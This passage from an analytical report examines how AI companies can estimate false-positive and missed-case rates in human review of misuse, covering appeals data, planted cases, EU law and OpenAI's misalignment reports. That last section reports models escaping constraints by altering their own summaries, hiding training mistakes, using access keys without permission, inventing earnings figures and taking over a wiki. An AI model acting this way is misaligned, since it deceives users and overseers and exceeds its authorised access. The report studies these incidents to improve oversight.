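Incidents are a poor basis for estimating an error rate because only some errors cause harm that anyone notices and traces back to the company. Van Rootselaar's case became public because she killed people. If a user whom reviewers wrongly dismissed never acts, or a scam victim never learns that the scammer used a chatbot, the company doesn't find out about the error. An incident can also become public long after staff knew about it, which makes it a failure to disclose rather than to detect. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German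 wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published a story in which unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

### Rereading the confirmed cases

The blind rereading recommended earlier also covers all 122 confirmed cases, so it can find false positives. If the second reviewer has the same error rates as the first and their mistakes are unrelated, she will reject about 62 of these cases. About 47 of those involve harmless users and about 14 involve real offenders, so blind rereading would find nearly all the wrongful actions but would also cast doubt on some correct ones.

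A second reviewer would find far fewer errors if both reviewers shared a bias, such as the one about violent fiction described earlier. Rereading also cannot supply evidence missing from the file, such as the messages that explained the father's photographs in the Google case.

### What appeals reveal

Appeals can supply that missing evidence, because the user may have a contract, a draft novel or a doctor's letter. Anthropic publishes how many users appeal bans and how many succeed. The table compares figures from Anthropic (2025) with the latest, from Anthropic (2026).

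| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,500 | 42,000 |
| Successful share of appeals | 4.2% | 10.6% |
| Successful appeals per 1,000 bans | 1.4 | 3.7 |

Anthropic granted 1,700 of 52,000 appeals, or about 3.3%, in the second half of 2025, and the success rate roughly tripled in the next six months. The company may have banned more people wrongly, granted appeals more readily, or banned a different kind of user. The totals do not show which of these happened, and they also include bans unrelated to misuse. For example, Anthropic lists opening an account from an unsupported country as a ground for a ban, and a user who can show where they live may win that appeal even though no reviewer misread a conversation.

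Neither the share of appeals that succeed nor the number that succeed per 1,000 bans is a false-positive rate. Few banned users appeal, and those who do may differ from the rest. In the running example, 50 of the 122 people are harmless. Suppose appeals succeed for 60% of harmless users and 10% of real offenders.

| Who appeals | Appeals | Successful appeals | Successful share of appeals | Successful share of bans |
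|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of harmless users, 10% of offenders | 22 | 10 | 44% | 8% |
| 10% of harmless users, 30% of offenders | 27 | 5 | 19% | 4% |

In both rows, 41% of the bans are wrong. The share of appeals that succeed could be higher or lower than that, depending on who appeals. The share of all bans overturned on appeal is far below 41% in both rows, because most harmless users never appeal and some who do are turned down. A user with a free account may open another one instead of appealing, and the father whom Google banned lost his appeal even though the police had cleared him.

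A company could better estimate how many of its bans are mistaken by treating a random sample of them as if the users had appealed. It would write to each person, invite an explanation and have a new reviewer decide the case. It should also record why each appeal succeeded. An appeal that succeeds on new evidence suggests that reviewers need to ask for more information before they act, while one that succeeds because a reviewer misread the conversation suggests a fault in training or in the rules.

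### When the answer key is wrong

All these methods compare a decision with a reference label, the answer the company treats as correct, but that label is sometimes wrong. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested AI judges that check factual answers against source documents. They changed one fact in each set of documents, had models answer questions from the altered versions, and asked the judges to compare the answers with the originals. If a judge flagged an answer that avoided the altered fact, they counted the flag as an apparent false alarm.

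A person then examined 25 of these apparent false alarms and confirmed none of them. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, genuine error, two labels were wrong, and one case was unclear. The labels recorded only whether an answer contained the planted error, while the judges' task was to find any error. For example, an answer about American accounting rules avoided the planted error but credited the stock-market regulator with a change that, according to the source, another body had made. Only six of nine apparent misses proved genuine on inspection.

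One person made all these decisions, on cases the researchers had picked to understand the disagreements. By the rule of three, up to about 12% of such flags could be false alarms. The judges were also checking facts, which is easier than judging a user's intentions. But the same mismatch can easily occur in a review queue. Suppose a company plants a conversation about network security, copied from a real user and labeled harmless, and a reviewer confirms it as misuse because the user also asked how to read his wife's messages. The company would record a false positive and might tell a good reviewer to be more lenient. It should read the apparent errors before it calculates anyone's score.

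### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some of these figures compulsory. The duties depend on the kind of service and its size.

| Article | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Online intermediaries, except small firms | A yearly report on moderation, including indicators of accuracy and possible error rates for automated tools, and the number of complaints. Platforms also report how many decisions they reversed |
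| 20 | Online platforms, except small firms | A free complaint system, open for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and software alone may not decide it |
| 42 | Very large platforms and search engines, designated by the European Commission, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Reports every six months, with the number of human moderators and the accuracy of automated tools for each official EU language, and the moderators' qualifications and language skills |

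Article 20 guarantees human involvement only when a user complains, so a platform can still make the first decision automatically. The article applies to online platforms, meaning services that store what users provide and spread it to the public. A shared chatbot or a user forum fits that description better than a private conversation, so it is unclear whether someone banned for a private chat can rely on Article 20. None of the three articles covers a company's review of its own agents, because the rules concern content that users provide.

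Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some features of Claude.ai as covered by the act. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* applies the act to more services, including ChatGPT, its search function and a developer forum. It cites Article 15 and Article 24, which adds figures on outside disputes and suspensions, but not Article 42, which adds a breakdown by language. OpenAI puts its figures on complaints from EU users in separate spreadsheets. Its general transparency page gives worldwide counts of government requests and child-safety reports, but not of bans or appeals.

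OpenAI's counting methods affect any error rate calculated from its spreadsheets. The company files warnings under suspensions of service, so dividing reversed decisions by suspensions would mix wrongly warned users with wrongly suspended ones. It also records several actions against one piece of content separately, and it sorts user reports by what the user alleged, even when the reviewer found a different violation.

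### OpenAI's misalignment reports

Reports on individual incidents can't give an error rate either, but they can show reviewers what to look for. After the wiki story, OpenAI promised criteria for disclosing unauthorised behaviour that falls short of a security breach. On 16 September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports.

Under the framework, any employee can flag a possible incident, and safety and alignment staff investigate it and decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a little more investigation within 12, but sets no deadline for complex cases. The Standard (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident would have been classed as complex, so the most serious cases may still take the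 longest to reach the public.

Two of the six cases bear directly on human review. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that an unreleased model altered the summaries it used to continue its work, to escape its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of this. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, altered summaries during training to hide its mistakes. In the earlier refund example, the reviewer thought deception was unlikely because a summary had lost the record of the failed tests. If the agent wrote that summary itself, she should first find out whether it left the failures out on purpose.

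In another case, a model used access keys without permission and still could not find the earnings figures a user wanted. It then invented the figures and presented them as coming from the requested source. Companies can model planted cases on such incidents, which would help with GovAI's fifth recommendation.

OpenAI warned that the six reports neither show how often misalignment occurs nor cover every known case. It also chooses which cases to publish. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, and is working on a way to report incidents to the American government. A longer list of incidents would be easier to interpret if OpenAI also published how many flags from employees it had investigated and how many it had decided not to disclose.

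*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has promised an early 2027 Community Safety Report on violence by users, along with new automatic measures. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. These measures will also create false positives, and a novelist whose chat ends abruptly may never complain. Another count of police referrals would not reveal either error rate, for the reasons given earlier. The report would be far more informative if it included results from planted cases and blind rereading.

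### Figures to publish

| Figure | What to publish with it |
|---|---|
| Share of traffic monitored | A separate figure for each type of deployment |
| Planted cases flagged, passed to a person and confirmed or escalated | Number planted, who wrote them, and time to human review |
| Estimated missed cases among unflagged conversations | Sample size and upper limit for each score band |
| Dismissals and confirmed cases that blind rereading reversed | Number reread and how a panel settled the disputes |
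| Bans, appeals and successful appeals | The ground for each ban and the reason each appeal succeeded |
| Error rates by language | Number of cases behind each rate |
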